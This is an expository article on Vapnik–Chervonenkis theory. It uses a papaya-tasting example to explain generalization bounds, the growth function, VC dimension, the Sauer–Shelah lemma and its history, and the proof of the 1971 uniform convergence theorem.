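# VC theory and its limits as an explanation of why machine learning works

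## Why does success on the training data not guarantee success on new data?

Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory, a branch of statistics and computer science, studies how a rule's error rate on the examples used to choose it relates to its error rate on new examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory in Moscow in the 1960s, and it became the foundation of statistical learning theory. Their central theorem gives a condition under which a single sample is enough to estimate the error rates of all the rules in a collection at once, even if the collection is infinite. For today's large neural networks, the resulting error bounds are too loose to be informative, and researchers have spent years looking for something better.

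### The learning problem

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the problem with an example about papayas. A newcomer to a Pacific island wants to predict whether a papaya will taste good from its color and softness. The color and softness are the input, and the label is "tasty" or "not tasty". A rule, also called a classifier or hypothesis, is a function that assigns one of the two labels to every possible input, including combinations of color and softness that nobody on the island has seen. To find a good rule, the newcomer buys n papayas, records the color and softness of each, and eats them. The n inputs with their labels are the training data.

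Before tasting any papayas, the newcomer restricts the learning method to a class of rules. A natural class here is the set of rectangles, where each rule calls a papaya tasty if its color lies between two limits and its softness lies between two others. The limits differ from rule to rule.

A rule's training error, or empirical risk, is the share of the n training papayas that it labels wrongly. Its true error, or risk, is the probability that it mislabels a new papaya from the same source. The newcomer can compute the training error of any rule in the class. The true error is what matters at the market, but the newcomer cannot compute it because it depends on how papayas of each kind are distributed over the island. The difference between a rule's true error and its training error is called the generalization gap.

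Data come from "the same source" when the same fixed process generates them. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes this process as a generator that produces inputs from a fixed but unknown probability distribution and a supervisor that labels each input, also according to a fixed but unknown distribution. The supervisor may be partly random, so two papayas of identical color and softness can taste different. This process produces each training example separately and in the same way, so statisticians call the examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The distribution can have any shape, but the theory assumes that it doesn't change. The theory therefore doesn't cover a newcomer who trains on one farmer's fruit in March and shops at another's stall in August. Whether real data ever come from such a fixed distribution is disputed.

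We can't observe the true error, so the obvious approach is to choose a rule with the lowest training error in the class. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The principle is older than its name, since the method of least squares, as Vapnik points out, is ERM with squared distance as the measure of error.

### One rule chosen in advance

Suppose first that the newcomer does no learning. A friend has already told them that orange papayas are tasty if they are slightly soft, and they only want to test this advice. They taste n papayas and count how often the advice is wrong.

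Each papaya is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with a probability equal to the rule's true error. The training error is the share of mistakes in n independent tosses, and by the law of large numbers it approaches the true error as n grows. The law by itself does not tell the newcomer how many papayas to buy. For that they need an inequality that holds at a definite n, and the usual choice is one that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In the general form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it concerns a sum of n independent random quantities, the i-th of which always lies between a_i and b_i. The probability that the sum lands at a distance t or more from its expected value is at most 2·exp(−2t²/Σ(b_i − a_i)²). Here the i-th quantity is 1 if the rule mislabels the i-th papaya and 0 if it does not, so every b_i − a_i equals 1 and the sum in the denominator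 is n. A gap of ε between the two error rates corresponds to t = nε. This leaves

P(|training error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Let δ be the probability of failure that the newcomer is willing to accept. The right-hand side is no larger than δ as soon as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.05 this is ln(40)/0.005, or 737.8, so 738 papayas are enough for the newcomer to be 95% sure that the friend's rule has a true error within five percentage points of the observed one. The calculation doesn't depend on the rule, the island or the true error, and this generality makes the number conservative. A normal approximation to the coin tosses gives about 385 even in the worst case, a rule that is wrong half the time.

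In *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture from his Caltech machine learning course, Abu-Mostafa (2012) calls this situation verification, as opposed to learning. Anyone who tests a finished model on held-out examples is in the same situation.

### A rule chosen because it fits

The newcomer could simply memorize the training data. If a papaya exactly matches one from the training data in color and softness, the newcomer gives it the same label, and labels every other papaya "not tasty". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work out this case for inputs spread evenly over a square of area 2, with the tasty papayas filling an inner square of area 1. The memorizing rule makes no mistakes on the training data, whatever the sample, so ERM may well select it if it is in the class. But when color and softness are measured on a continuous scale, the chance that a new papaya exactly matches an old one is zero.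 The rule therefore labels every new papaya "not tasty" and is wrong about half of them. Its training error is 0 and its true error is 1/2, however large n is.

This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a rule chosen before seeing the sample. The newcomer wrote their list of colors and softnesses afterward. If they had written it before going to the market and adopted the rule "tasty if on the list", the inequality would have applied, and the tasting would have shown that the rule was worthless. By the inequality, at most 5% of samples are misleading about any given rule, but the misleading samples differ from rule to rule. A method that searches through many rules for the one that looks best on the sample is therefore likely to choose a rule about which that sample is misleading.

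Searching through many rules can turn up one that fits the training data by luck. In an example from Abu-Mostafa, a fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads ten times in a row, but if 1,000 fair coins are each flipped ten times, the chance that at least one comes up all heads is roughly 62%. The same calculation applies to a newcomer at the market with ten papayas and a thousand rules, each of which guesses at random and independently of the others. More often than not, at least one rule gets all ten right. When one does, ERM selects a rule with a perfect record on those papayas and a true error of one half.

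Trained researchers missed this point in the 1960s. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015) describes a 1962 paper by W. H. Highleyman, the first Chervonenkis knew of to treat learning as the minimization of empirical risk. Highleyman argued that since the training error of any rule converges to its true error, minimizing one must in the long run amount to minimizing the other. Yakov Khurgin and his student Loginov went further and calculated that about 300 observations would bring a learner within 10% of the best achievable error, with no restriction on the rules. In the summer of 1965, Khurgin defended the argument to Chervonenkis, saying that because the estimate is good for any rule, it is good for all of them, including the one the method picks. Chervonenkis answered that a person met at random in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but the odds are different in a Moscow venereal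 clinic. He compared looking for the best rule to going to the clinic. The search favors rules whose training error happens to be below their true error, so an estimate that is good for any rule fixed in advance may be poor for the rule the method picks.

### The repair for finitely many rules

Every rule in the class needs to have about the same error rate on the training sample as on new data. Then whichever rule the method chooses will do about as well on new data as it did on the sample.

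Suppose the class holds N rules. For each of them, the samples on which its training error misses its true error by more than ε have a total probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether the events are independent or not. This elementary fact is the union bound, and it gives

P(some rule in the class has a gap above ε) ≤ 2N·exp(−2nε²).

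Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n yields a sufficient sample size of

n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

For a million rules, again with ε = δ = 0.05, the newcomer needs 3,501 papayas, less than five times as many as for the friend's single rule. Every further tenfold increase in the number of rules adds only about 460 papayas. The sample size grows this slowly because the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality makes it depend on the logarithm of the number of rules. Chebyshev's inequality, which is older and cruder, bounds the failure probability for one rule by 1/(4nε²). With that bound, the newcomer would need 2,000 papayas for a single rule and two billion for a million rules.

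When every rule's training error is within ε of its true error, ERM selects a rule whose true error is at most 2ε (here ten percentage points) above that of the best rule in the class. The selected rule's true error is at most ε above its training error. Its training error is no higher than the best rule's training error, which is at most ε above the best rule's true error. This does not guarantee a low true error, because even the best rule in the class may be poor.

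N must count every rule that the method could have selected on any sample, including rules it never looked at on this one. If a newcomer studies the tasting notes, thinks of one rule and then declares a class with N = 1, the figure of 738 does not apply. For the same reason, the class must be fixed before the data are seen.

A finite class can also be far too big to learn from a practical number of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that can be written as a C++ program of at most a billion bits, for which the formula gives a sample size of about 139 billion.

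### Why infinite classes need another way of counting

The newcomer's original rectangles form an infinite class, because each of the four limits can be any real number. The formula therefore requires infinitely many papayas. But a computer stores each limit in, say, 64 bits, which allows at most 2²⁵⁶ different rectangles, and about 36,200 papayas are then enough. This result is usable but odd, because with 32-bit numbers it drops to about 18,500, although the two sets of rectangles are practically the same. The formula is measuring the wrong thing if its result depends this much on the computer's precision.

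The union bound is too loose here because it adds up the failure probabilities as if no two rules ever failed on the same sample. Two rectangles whose edges differ very slightly label almost every papaya the same way, so a sample that is misleading about one is nearly always misleading about the other. The bound still counts both failure probabilities in full, and with infinitely many near-copies the sum grows without limit.

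Even in an infinite class of rules, the largest gap between training error and error on new data can shrink to zero as n grows. Statisticians call this uniform convergence, and it holds for the class of all softness thresholds ("tasty if at least this soft"). The class of all rules that say "tasty" for some finite list of inputs is also infinite, but it contains a memorizing rule for every sample, so on the island of the two squares its largest gap never falls below 1/2. Some property other than the number of rules must separate the two classes. Rules that agree on all n papayas in a sample have the same training error, and n papayas allow at most 2ⁿ different labelings, so we can count labelings instead of rules, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did with their growth function.

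### From Bernoulli to Moscow

Jacob Bernoulli proved the law of large numbers for a single event, and his proof was published posthumously in 1713. Valery Glivenko and Francesco Paolo Cantelli proved the first uniform version in 1933. For any softness a, let F(a) be the probability that a papaya's softness is at most a, and let Fₙ(a) be the share of papayas in a sample of n whose softness is at most a. Bernoulli's law covers one value of a at a time. By the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, the largest difference between Fₙ(a) and F(a) over all values of a goes to zero with probability one as n grows.

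Vapnik and Chervonenkis came to the problem through pattern recognition, without knowing the theorem. They began working together in 1962 at Moscow's Institute of Automation and Remote Control, on machines that learn to recognize patterns. By March 1963 they had a bound for finite classes, covering the case where the selected rule makes no training errors. A rule with a true error above ε gets n labels right with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one such rule among N does so is less than N(1 − ε)ⁿ. For a million rules and ε = δ = 0.05, fewer than 340 examples are enough, about a tenth of the general figure. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) calls the presence of N in this bound a real breakthrough, strange as that may seem now, because colleagues like Khurgin saw no need for it. Other critics complained that the result covered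 only a very special case, with finitely many rules and no training errors. According to *Measures of Complexity* (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015), this complaint led the two to the growth function.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved the infinite case in the summer of 1966. Chervonenkis dates the draft of the main results to July of that year, and recalls that they came across Glivenko's theorem only later, while preparing the final version. They hoped that Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet probabilist, would present their short announcement to the Academy of Sciences. Kolmogorov passed it to Boris Gnedenko, who, according to Gammerman and Vovk, told them that their work was not statistics. The director of their own institute presented it instead, and it appeared in 1968. Bottou, in *In hindsight*, regards this three-page paper as the true beginning of statistical learning theory.

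The full proofs followed in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971). The paper gives a sufficient condition that holds for any distribution, and a necessary and sufficient condition that depends on the distribution. It includes Glivenko's theorem as a worked example less than a page long.

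## How do the growth function and the VC dimension measure a class of rules?

Rules that agree on all n papayas in a sample have the same training error, so the newcomer is in effect choosing among groups of rules that agree. There are at most 2ⁿ such groups, and often far fewer.

Rules in the same group can still differ in true error, because they may disagree about papayas that the newcomer didn't buy. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used a second sample of n papayas to stand in for the rest of the island, so that only the labelings of 2n papayas mattered. Chervonenkis recalls that the growth function dates from the same day, in the summer of 1966. They already knew in 1963 that a flat boundary can divide K points in p-dimensional space in roughly Kᵖ/p! ways, and they applied this to inputs made of p yes-or-no features, of which there are only 2ᵖ. That count covered every possible input, so it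 didn't help with measurements on a continuous scale. The growth function counts labelings of only the inputs in a sample, which is always finite.

### Labelings, shattering and dimension

The growth function Π(n) of a class is the largest number of different labelings that the class can produce on any n inputs. The number for a particular set of n inputs, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis call the index of the class on the sample, may be smaller. Since Π(n) is the maximum over all sets of n inputs, it depends only on the class, and the newcomer can work it out without buying a papaya or knowing how papayas are distributed over the island. But it describes the worst possible set of n papayas, which may be very different from the ones on sale.

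A class shatters a set of n inputs if it can produce all 2ⁿ possible labelings of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. Equivalently, d is the largest n at which Π(n) equals 2ⁿ. If Π(n) is below 2ⁿ at one n, it is also below 2ⁿ at every larger n, because a class that shatters a set also shatters all its subsets.

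Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that the word "some" matters in this definition. One shattered set of three inputs is enough to show that d is at least 3, but showing that d is less than 4 requires proving that the class shatters no set of four.

### Thresholds, intervals and rectangles

If we line up four papayas from firmest to softest and write T for tasty and N for not tasty, the softness thresholds ("tasty if at least this soft") can produce only five labelings: NNNN, NNNT, NNTT, NTTT and TTTT. These differ only in where the N's stop. With n papayas there are n + 1 possible stopping places, so Π(n) = n + 1. The VC dimension is 1, because a single papaya can get either label, but no threshold can label two papayas TN, which would make the firmer one tasty and the softer one not.

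Now suppose the rule labels a papaya tasty if its softness lies between two limits. In the same row, any T's must form one unbroken run, as in NTTN. There are n(n + 1)/2 such runs, and one more labeling has no T, so Π(n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 1. Two papayas can get all four labelings. Three can get seven of the eight, all but TNT, because an interval that contains the two outer papayas also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

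The newcomer's original rectangles set limits on both color and softness. Suppose color runs from left to right and softness from bottom to top, and four papayas are placed like the 12, 3, 6 and 9 on a clock face. Whichever of the four the newcomer calls tasty, the smallest rectangle around them leaves out the others. The class therefore shatters this set, so d is at least 4. This bound requires only one shattered set of four, not all of them. The class doesn't shatter the four corners of an upright square, for example, because a rectangle that contains two opposite corners contains all four.

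Rectangles cannot produce every possible labeling of five papayas, however the papayas are arranged. Schapire and Jin (2014) give the standard argument in *COS 511*, lecture notes from a Princeton course. The leftmost, rightmost, topmost and bottommost papayas number at most four, so at least one of the five is left over. Any rectangle that contains these outermost papayas also contains the rest, so no rectangle can label the outermost ones tasty and the rest not tasty, and d = 4.

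The same idea limits how many labelings rectangles can produce on larger samples. If a rectangle labels some of the n papayas as tasty, the outermost of those (at most four) determine the smallest rectangle around them all, and so determine the labeling. So there can't be more labelings than ways to choose at most four of the n papayas. For 100 papayas, that limit is 4,087,976, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) conceivable labelings.

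Unlike a count of the rules, this number does not depend on how many bits the computer uses to store each limit. Schapire and Jin also note that the VC dimension of a finite class of N rules is at most log₂ N, since shattering d inputs takes at least 2ᵈ different rules. For rectangles with 64-bit limits, this bound is 256, but the VC dimension is at most 4 at any precision.

### Half-planes and half-spaces

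Suppose next that the newcomer draws a straight line across the chart of color and softness and calls everything on one side tasty. Three papayas that don't lie on a line can get all eight labelings, because a line can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on the same side. If the three papayas do lie on a line, some labelings are impossible, because no line can separate the middle one from the other two.

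Any four papayas have a labeling that no line produces, so d = 3. If one papaya lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can label it not tasty and the other three tasty, because a half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle. If the four are the corners of a quadrilateral with no dent, no line can label one diagonal pair tasty and the other pair not, because the point where the diagonals cross would have to lie on both sides of the line. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, describes this case. If three or more of the papayas lie on one line, the previous paragraph's objection applies.

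Thomas Cover found the exact count of labelings in 1965. His formula, reproduced in *Linear separability* (2015), implies that half-planes produce n² − n + 2 labelings on any n points in the plane, as long as no three lie on a line. That is 14 of the 16 possible labelings for four points and 92 of the 1,024 for ten. Cover and Efron trace their version of the underlying geometric theorem to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

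Vapnik and Chervonenkis count labelings by exchanging the roles of inputs and rules. Their rules are half-planes that exclude the origin, each the set of points (x₁, x₂) with φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ ≥ 1. Each rule is given by a pair of numbers (φ₁, φ₂), so it can be drawn as a point on a second chart. Each papaya becomes a line on that chart, with the rules that label it tasty on one side and the other rules on the other. Ten papayas make ten lines, which cut the chart into at most 56 regions. All the rules in a region label the ten papayas the same way, so the infinitely many rules produce at most 56 different labelings.

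With p measurements per papaya instead of two, the line becomes a flat (p − 1)-dimensional boundary and the rules become half-spaces in p dimensions. Their VC dimension is p + 1, which is 257 for images of 16 by 16 pixels, where p = 256. It is at least p + 1 because half-spaces can produce every labeling of the origin and the p points at distance 1 from it, one along each axis. If y₀ is the desired label at the origin and yᵢ is the desired label at the point on the i-th axis, with +1 for tasty and −1 for not tasty, then the sign of y₀/2 + y₁x₁ + … + y_p x_p gives the right label at every one of these points. The VC dimension is at most p + 1 because, by Radon's theorem, any p + 2 points can be divided into two groups whose smallest enclosing convex regions share a point. No flat boundary separates such groups, just as no line separates the two diagonal pairs. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial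 on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, derives the same dimension from linear independence.

The half-spaces in the 1971 paper have dimension p, because leaving out the origin costs them one dimension.

### Classes of infinite dimension

Some classes have infinite VC dimension. Vapnik and Chervonenkis give the example of all open sets on a segment of the line. Whichever of the n papayas the newcomer wants to call tasty, they can put an interval around each one, small enough to miss all the others, and the union of these intervals is an open set. Every labeling is therefore possible, so Π(n) = 2ⁿ for every n and d is infinite. The memorizing class, in which each rule labels only a finite list of inputs "tasty", also has infinite dimension, since any selection from the sample is such a list.

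A class of rules that are each simple to write down can also have infinite dimension. *Introduction to Machine Learning* considers rules that call a papaya tasty if its softness falls in one of finitely many intervals. The class has infinite dimension because it sets no limit on the number of intervals. If each rule can use at most k intervals, the dimension drops to 2k, because the alternating labeling TNT…T of 2k + 1 papayas needs k + 1 intervals, one for each T.

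### Why counting parameters doesn't work

In several of these examples, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in a rule. A threshold has one and a rectangle has four. But a class can have a parameter count higher than its dimension. The rules "tasty if the softness is at least a + b + c" have three parameters, yet they are the same rules as the thresholds, so their dimension is 1.

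The opposite case is more surprising. Burges describes a class with one parameter and infinite dimension, and credits it to Esther Levin and John Denker. A rule in this class calls a papaya of softness x tasty if sin(αx) is positive, and α is the only number the newcomer can adjust. Let the papayas have softness 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so that the i-th has softness 10⁻ⁱ. For any labeling, set

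α = π(1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over all papayas i that should be "not tasty").

Suppose the newcomer wants the labels TNT. Only the second papaya should be "not tasty", so α = π(1 + 100) = 101π, and the three values of αx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. The sine is positive in the first half of each cycle of length 2π and negative in the second half. The first value is 0.1π past five full cycles, so its sine is positive. The second is just past π, so its sine is negative. The third is between 0 and π, so its sine is positive, which gives the labels TNT.

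The trick works for any number of papayas because the decimal digits of α/π list the labels, and a real number can have as many digits as needed. Multiplying by 10⁻ⁱ moves the i-th papaya's digit to the units place, where a 1 adds π to the angle and flips the sign of the sine. The digits to its left add multiples of 10π, which are whole cycles, and the digits to its right add too little to matter. If the computer keeps only 64 bits of α, the class has at most 2⁶⁴ rules, so its VC dimension is at most 64.

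There are still sets of papayas that the sine class cannot label in every possible way. Burges gives the example of four papayas of softness 1, 2, 3 and 4 (in any unit), which it cannot label TTNT. If δ is the value of αx for the first papaya, ignoring whole cycles, the first two labels require δ to lie between 0 and π/2, and the third then requires it to be at least π/3. So 4δ lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, and the fourth papaya is labelled "not tasty".

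Such failures are exceptional, though. *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) proves that the functions c·sin(ωx) can approximate any values arbitrarily closely on a finite set of points in [0, 1], provided the points are rationally independent, meaning that no sum of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. Points drawn at random from the interval have this property with probability one. The sine class therefore shatters practically every sample that could be collected with infinitely precise measurements, and the powers of ten only make the proof easy to follow.

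### Polynomial or exponential, and nothing in between

The growth functions so far are either polynomials, like n + 1 and n² − n + 2, or exactly 2ⁿ. One might expect other classes to fall in between, with a growth function like 2 to the power √n. The 1971 paper rules this out. Let m be the smallest sample size at which Π(m) is less than 2ᵐ. If there is no such m, then Π(n) = 2ⁿ for all n. If there is one, then

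Π(n) ≤ nᵐ + 1 for every n ≥ 1.

Since m is the first size at which shattering fails, it equals d + 1, and so the exponent in the 1971 statement is d + 1. The best possible exponent is d, as a sharper version of the bound shows:

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d).

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n, and the sum is the number of ways to choose at most d of them. This bound is the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

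The lemma gives a strong bound under a weak assumption. Suppose only that, on every set of four inputs, a class misses at least one of the 16 possible labelings. There are 3,921,225 sets of four among 100 inputs, and the class misses at least one labeling on each. By the lemma, it can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ labelings of all 100 inputs.

### The proof

Let Φ(d,n) be the sum of binomials above. The claim is that a class of dimension at most d produces at most Φ(d,n) labelings on any n inputs. The proof uses induction, deriving the claim for n inputs from the claim for n − 1.

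The two starting cases are n = 0 and d = 0. With no inputs, there is only the empty labeling, and Φ(d,0) = 1. If d = 0, the class doesn't shatter any single input, so all its rules agree on every input. This leaves one labeling, and Φ(0,n) = 1.

The induction step uses a table that lists each labeling the class produces on the n inputs as a row, with one column per input. Erasing the last column makes some pairs of rows identical, because they differed only in the label of the last input. Of the distinct shortened rows, let a be the number that come from a single original row and b the number that come from a pair. The original table had a + 2b rows, and the shortened one has a + b distinct rows.

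The a + b shortened rows are the labelings that the class produces on the first n − 1 inputs, so by assumption there are at most Φ(d,n−1) of them.

Suppose the b rows that come from pairs shatter some set of d inputs among the first n − 1. The original table contains each of these rows twice, once with each label for the last input, so the class would produce every labeling of those d inputs together with the last one. It would then shatter d + 1 inputs, which contradicts the definition of d. The b rows therefore form a class of dimension at most d − 1, and by assumption b is at most Φ(d−1,n−1).

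Adding the two bounds gives

a + 2b = (a + b) + b ≤ Φ(d,n−1) + Φ(d−1,n−1) = Φ(d,n).

The last equality holds because any choice of at most d of the n inputs either leaves out the last input and takes at most d of the others, or includes it and takes at most d − 1 of the others. This completes the proof.

For example, intervals produce seven labelings of three papayas: NNN, NNT, NTN, NTT, TNN, TTN and TTT. Removing the last column leaves NN, NT and TT twice each, and TN only once because intervals cannot produce TNT. So a = 1, b = 3 and a + 2b = 7. The three rows that occur twice are exactly the labelings that thresholds produce on two papayas, and thresholds have dimension 1, one less than intervals.

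Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the same division into single and doubled rows, but they argued by contradiction and started from a looser bound. Their lemma shows only that a class that doesn't shatter even one input has fewer than n + 1 labelings, when it has exactly one. This slack carries over to higher dimensions, so their bound is Π(n) < Φ(d+1,n).

### The numbers for dimension 3

The table compares these bounds for a class of dimension 3. Half-planes are one such class.

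| n | All labelings, 2ⁿ | Largest possible Π(n) when d = 3 | Π(n) for half-planes | 1971 bound, n⁴ + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 82 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 | 92 | 10,001 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 166,751 | 9,902 | 100,000,001 |

The 1971 bound is weaker than the trivial bound 2ⁿ until n reaches 17, but at n = 100 it is smaller than 2ⁿ by a factor of about 10²².

The numbers in the third column can't be improved without knowing more about the class. For example, one class consists of the rules that call at most three inputs tasty and all others not tasty. It shatters any three inputs and no four, and on n inputs it produces every labeling with at most three T's, which makes exactly Φ(3,n). Half-planes have the same VC dimension but produce far fewer labelings on large samples, so the VC dimension doesn't determine the growth function.

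For calculations, a single power is handier than a sum of binomials. Schapire and Jin show that for n ≥ d ≥ 1,

Φ(d,n) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ.

Multiplying the sum by (d/n)ᵈ turns each term into C(n,i)(d/n)ᵈ, which is at most C(n,i)(d/n)ⁱ because d/n is at most 1. By the binomial theorem, these larger terms add up to at most (1 + d/n)ⁿ, which is at most eᵈ, so the original sum is at most (en/d)ᵈ. For d = 3 and n = 100, this bound is about 744,000, more than four times the exact sum. The gap has less effect on the sample sizes for finite classes, because they depend on the logarithm of the count. The natural logarithm is 12.0 for the exact sum and 13.5 for the bound, compared with 69.3 for 2¹⁰⁰.

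### Sauer, Shelah and Perles

Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced the dichotomy in 1968, omitting the proof for lack of space, and published the proof in 1971. Norbert Sauer, a mathematician in Calgary with no interest in learning machines, published the sharp bound in 1972. According to *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, Paul Erdős asked him during a visit to Calgary whether the bound was true, and Sauer found a proof within a few weeks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis included the sharp bound in their 1974 book. Richard Dudley, who reviewed their work for *Mathematical Reviews*, thought it plausible that they had found it independently.

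Saharon Shelah's claim to the lemma is harder to establish. In *A Combinatorial Problem*, Shelah (1972) solved problems about infinite sets that Erdős and Michael Makkai had raised, and applied the results to model theory, a branch of logic. Bottou (2011), in *About the origins of the VC lemma*, quotes two mathematicians who looked for the lemma in Shelah's work and couldn't find it, but *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* reports that Dudley found it in a definition there. Micha Perles's name is also often attached to the lemma. Sauer had heard that Shelah once asked Perles to prove such a lemma, that Perles did, and that Shelah later asked him again because both had forgotten about it. Bottou found no trace of either proof.

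The vocabulary came later. The statistician Michael Steele coined the term "shattered sets", and Dudley introduced the abbreviation "VC". Dudley told Bottou that he didn't know who first used "VC dimension" in its present sense.

*VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) gives a new proof of the lemma using linear algebra. It treats the labelings of n inputs as the corners of an n-dimensional cube. If a set of corners has VC dimension d, any polynomial of degree at most n − d − 1 that is zero at every corner outside the set must be zero at all corners. The number of corners outside the set is therefore at least the dimension of the space of such polynomials, C(n,0) + … + C(n,n−d−1). Since the cube has 2ⁿ corners, the set itself has at most Φ(d,n).

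## What did Vapnik and Chervonenkis prove, and how does the proof work?

When the VC dimension d is finite, the growth function is at most polynomial, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this fact to bound the generalization gaps of all the rules at once. Their best-known theorem, the second in the 1971 paper, covers every class of rules, every distribution and every n of at least 2/ε²:

P(some rule in the class has a gap above ε) ≤ 4·Π(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8).

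The bound for N rules was 2N·exp(−2nε²). This one replaces N with 2Π(2n), and its exponent is 16 times smaller. When d is finite, doubling n multiplies the polynomial limit on Π(2n) by about 2ᵈ but squares the exponential factor, so the right-hand side goes to zero. When d is infinite, Π(2n) is 4ⁿ, which grows faster than the exponential factor shrinks, so the bound is useless. The bound also holds without the condition on n, because for smaller n the right-hand side is above 3 and no probability exceeds 1.

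Vapnik and Chervonenkis write about events and their relative frequencies. To apply their theorem to learning, we let each rule's event be that the rule mislabels a papaya. The probability of this event is the rule's true error, and its relative frequency in the sample is the training error. Once the newcomer has tasted the papayas, a rule's labels and its mistakes determine each other, so there are exactly as many patterns of mistakes as labelings.

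### A second sample in place of the island

The true error depends on all the papayas on the island, but the growth function counts labelings of a finite sample. The proof therefore begins by replacing the true error with the error rate on a second sample of n papayas, drawn from the same source. This second sample, which textbooks call the ghost sample, exists only in the argument.

Suppose at least one rule has a training error more than ε away from its true error, and we pick one such rule. The choice depends on the training sample, but we make it before drawing the second sample, so the law of large numbers for a single rule applies to the rule's error rate on the second sample. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this error rate is more than ε/2 away from the true error is at most 1/(nε²), which is at most one half when n is at least 2/ε².

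So at least half the time, the second sample puts the rule's error rate within ε/2 of the true error, while the training sample puts it more than ε away. The two samples then disagree by more than ε/2. It follows that

P(some gap exceeds ε) ≤ 2·P(some rule's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2).

Chebyshev's inequality was too weak for a union bound over a million rules, but it is strong enough for this step, which only requires showing that a probability is at least one half.

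### Splitting 2n papayas in two

All 2n papayas come independently from one source, so every order of them is equally likely. We can therefore imagine drawing all 2n together, shuffling them, and dealing n into each sample, instead of drawing the training sample first and the second sample after it. We then hold the 2n papayas fixed, so that only the shuffle is random.

For example, let n be 10 and suppose a rule mislabels six of the 20 papayas. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten that form the training sample. In 68,640 of them, each sample gets three of the mistakes. The mistakes divide four to two in 90,090, five to one in 24,024 and six to none in 2,002. The error rates on the two samples therefore differ by 40 percentage points or more in about 14% of the splits.

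If a rule mislabels m of the 2n papayas, then C(m,k)·C(2n−m,n−k) splits put exactly k of the mistakes in the training sample, and in those splits the two error rates differ by |2k − m|/n. The fraction of bad splits is the sum of these counts over every k that makes the difference at least ε/2, divided by C(2n,n). Vapnik and Chervonenkis state that this fraction is at most 2·exp(−ε²n/8) for any m, but they omit the "simple but long computation" behind the bound.

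Hoeffding proved in 1963 that his inequality also holds for draws without replacement, which provides a shortcut. A rule's error rate on all 2n papayas is the average of its rates on the two samples. If those rates differ by ε/2, the training error is ε/4 away from the average. Replacing ε with ε/4 in 2·exp(−2nε²) gives 2·exp(−ε²n/8), which is why the exponent is 16 times smaller than for a finite class.

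This step involves only counting, and the fraction of bad splits depends only on n, m and ε. It would be the same if someone had picked the 2n papayas by hand. The unknown distribution enters the proof through the comparison between the error on the second sample and the true error, and through the assumption that all orders of the papayas are equally likely. A version of the theorem for finite populations can therefore keep the counting and change the rest.

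### One term for each labeling

With the 2n papayas fixed, the class produces at most Π(2n) labelings of them. Rules that agree on all 2n papayas make the same mistakes, so any split that is bad for one of them is bad for the others. The union bound then needs only one term for each labeling, even if infinitely many rules share it:

fraction of splits that are bad for some rule ≤ Π(2n)·2·exp(−ε²n/8).

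This holds for every set of 2n papayas, so it also holds on average over the sets that might be drawn from the island. Multiplying by the factor of 2 from the second-sample step then gives the theorem.

The union bound over labelings would not work without the other two steps. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that a list of labelings covers all the gaps only after the second sample has replaced the true error. The papayas must also be fixed before the shuffle, because the union bound requires a list of labelings that doesn't depend on chance.

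Vapnik and Chervonenkis also assume that the largest gap in the class is a measurable function of the sample, so that the event "some rule has a gap above ε" has a probability. This is not guaranteed when the class has uncountably many rules. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) shows that if the rules depend on their parameters in a well-behaved (Borel) way, as rectangles depend on their four limits, then the bad event in the second-sample step is an analytic set. Every probability distribution assigns a definite probability to such a set once negligible sets are included. The assumption therefore matters little for the classes that people use.

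### What the theorem gives to ERM

Setting the right-hand side of the theorem equal to δ and solving for ε turns it into a statement about a sample of given size. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a gap of at most

√( 8·(ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

The Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that ln Π(2n) is at most d·ln(2en/d) once 2n is at least d, so the bound on the gap shrinks roughly like √(d·ln(n/d)/n). The guarantee covers every rule, so it holds even if the learning method doesn't find the rule with the lowest training error.

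By the same argument as for a finite class, if every gap is at most ε, the rule ERM chooses has a true error at most 2ε above that of the best rule in the class.

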